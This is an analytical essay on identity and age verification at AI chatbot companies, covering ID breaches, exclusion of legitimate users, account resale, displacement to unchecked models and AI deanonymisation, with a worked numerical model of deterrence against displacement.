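Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, cites the European Union's age-checking app as an example of zero-knowledge proofs. Users set up the app with a government ID or similar document, and websites then receive only proof of age. But a security consultant claimed he could hack a public version in under two minutes. An app can be insecure even if the mathematics behind it is sound. Kolas also stresses that somebody still has to check an ID at the start, and hackers can attack that stage.

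The method has other limits. The proof shows only that a phone holds a valid certificate, so someone other than the certificate's owner could be using the phone. The chatbot company may still learn the user's name from a credit card or from the conversation itself. If the user plans a serious crime, the police can't get his name from the credential unless the designers have built in a way to recover it, which would weaken everyone else's privacy. For now the choice is mostly theoretical for AI users, because Anthropic and OpenAI reject digital IDs such as mobile driver's licenses in their identity checks.

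### Costs and replies

Stolen IDs are the most obvious danger. Kolas recounts how hackers broke into a contractor for the chat service Discord and exposed about 70,000 government IDs. Users had submitted them to appeal automated estimates that they might be minors. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager may also be asked for ID. In September 2026, a service on the dark web was offering 153 million scans of American and Canadian driver's licenses. Reports traced them to IDScan.net, which mainly checks ages in person and in shops, so the case is evidence about the danger of storing ID scans rather than about online age checks.

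Deleting age-verification images quickly limits how many a hacker could steal at once. If 10,000 people a day verified their age (an invented figure), a company that deleted the images after a week would hold about 70,000 at any time, while one that kept them for a year would hold 3.65 million. A hacker who stayed inside the system could still copy new images as they arrived.

People may also stop asking sensitive questions. A man worried about his drinking might ask a chatbot about it before he tells anyone he knows, but not if he has to upload his passport first. In Revealing Reality's interviews with social media users, most of those who relied on anonymity would have accepted the platform knowing who they were, so the effect may be modest. But they might have answered differently about chatbot conversations, which are usually more private than social media posts.

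Avoiding ID doesn't always protect privacy either. OpenAI estimates users' ages by analyzing their habits and the topics they discuss, and it stops once a person has verified their age. Limiting ID checks to risky capabilities would spare the man with the drinking problem, but people who apply for those capabilities may also have to let the company retain their data. Anthropic requires this of members of its security program, with some exceptions for organizations.

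Any ID requirement also excludes people. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an independent developer describes submitting an ID and a selfie, seeing the process succeed, and then getting the status "Identity rejected" with no chance to retry. In *Organization Verification Policy*, another user asks whether a Russian passport disqualifies its holder wherever they live. Two posts can't show how often this happens, but the written rules exclude some people by design, since independent researchers, however skilled, can't apply for the higher levels of access at either company.

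Companies can reduce this problem by accepting other evidence and allowing appeals. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants to its security program reapply after seven days, and small firms that lack formal accreditation can submit evidence such as a redacted test report. These options make access fairer but give impostors more ways to try to get in.

Some users will borrow or buy a verified account. Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that OpenAI's limit on how many organizations one ID can verify cuts off people who collect accounts in bulk and resell access. The limit probably makes this trade harder, but a person can still rent out their one account or run prompts for paying strangers. The name in the company's records would then belong to the wrong person. Both companies forbid passing on this kind of access without permission. Since September 1, OpenAI has required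 individuals in Daybreak to use a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. This stops someone from logging in with only a stolen password, but the owner can still hand over the device.

Other users will switch to AI systems that don't check identity. Huxiu describes people who responded to ChatGPT's ID requests by saying they might as well run a model on their own computers. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many models capable of hacking, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

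Identity checks at the leading AI companies could do more against sophisticated hacking than against image abuse. Someone who switches to a weaker model to avoid the checks may be much less able to break into a well-defended network. Switching would make little difference to someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate, because people on the image forums who make such pictures already use models on their own computers.

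AI may also weaken the privacy of people who never show an ID. The Tom's Guide article *AI can now identify anonymous internet users* describes a system that extracts clues from someone's pseudonymous posts, such as their job, their city or a conference they attended. It then searches for matching public profiles and compares them with the posts. In some experiments, about 90% of the matches it proposed were correct.

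That figure, known as precision, doesn't measure how many people the system can identify. Suppose it examined 1,000 forum members and named 100 of them. At 90% precision, 90 names would be right, 10 innocent people would face suspicion, and 900 members would remain anonymous. The result also depends on how much people reveal about themselves, so a criminal who reveals little may be harder to identify than a teenager who posts freely.

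If people come to believe that anyone can unmask a pseudonym, peer anonymity could shrink without any law or company policy. That might restrain some members of abusive forums. It could also silence people who use pseudonyms to ask about an illness or to escape a violent partner, and they have no company to appeal to if somebody unmasks them.

### A million users

To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and 1,000 of them seek to do serious harm. The company starts to require ID from everyone, which deters 400 of the 1,000 from using the service for harm. Of those 400, 200 give up and 200 go to another service or model. Of the 999,000 harmless users, 5% (49,950 people) leave because they can't or won't verify their identity.

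The company now has 600 harmful users instead of 1,000, a fall of 40%. But 800 people are still seeking harm somewhere, so the overall fall is only 20%. About 250 harmless users have left for each harmful user who gave up.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Harmful users who give up | Harmless users who leave | Harmless users who leave for each who gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
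| Original example | 200 | 49,950 | 250 |
| 90% of the 400 go elsewhere | 40 | 49,950 | 1,249 |
| None of the 400 go elsewhere | 400 | 49,950 | 125 |
| Only 1% of harmless users leave | 200 | 9,990 | 50 |
| Only 20,000 users need ID, including all 1,000 harmful ones | 200 | 950 | 5 |

The last row shows that if the harm requires a capability few people want, and only those people are checked, far fewer people have to verify their identity. The row is optimistic because it is based on all 1,000 harmful users needing that capability. It wouldn't apply to threats or insults, which any model could write.

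Whether total harm falls also depends on how much harm the 200 who went elsewhere do there. Suppose each harmful user originally did one unit of harm, for a total of 1,000. If each of the 200 does *m* units elsewhere, the total becomes 600 + 200 × *m*. If they use a weaker model and do half as much harm (*m* = 0.5), the total falls to 700. If they find a model with fewer safeguards and do twice as much (*m* = 2), the total stays at 1,000. If they do three times as much, it rises to 1,200.

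More generally, if the checks deter *D* people, and a share *d* of them go elsewhere and do *m* times as much harm there, total harm falls by *D* × (1 − *d* × *m*). The direction of the change depends on the values assumed for *d* and *m*, because total harm falls only if *d* × *m* is less than 1. Deterring more people makes the change larger but can't turn an increase into a decrease.

A company that requires identity checks can't tell from its own logs whether the checks stop harmful use or move it elsewhere. If its harmful users fell from 1,000 to 600, the logs would look the same whether the other 400 had given up or had all moved to a model that refuses nothing. To estimate the checks' effect, researchers would have to look for the harm itself, for example in police reports or in new images of private individuals on forums, and compare places with and without the checks.
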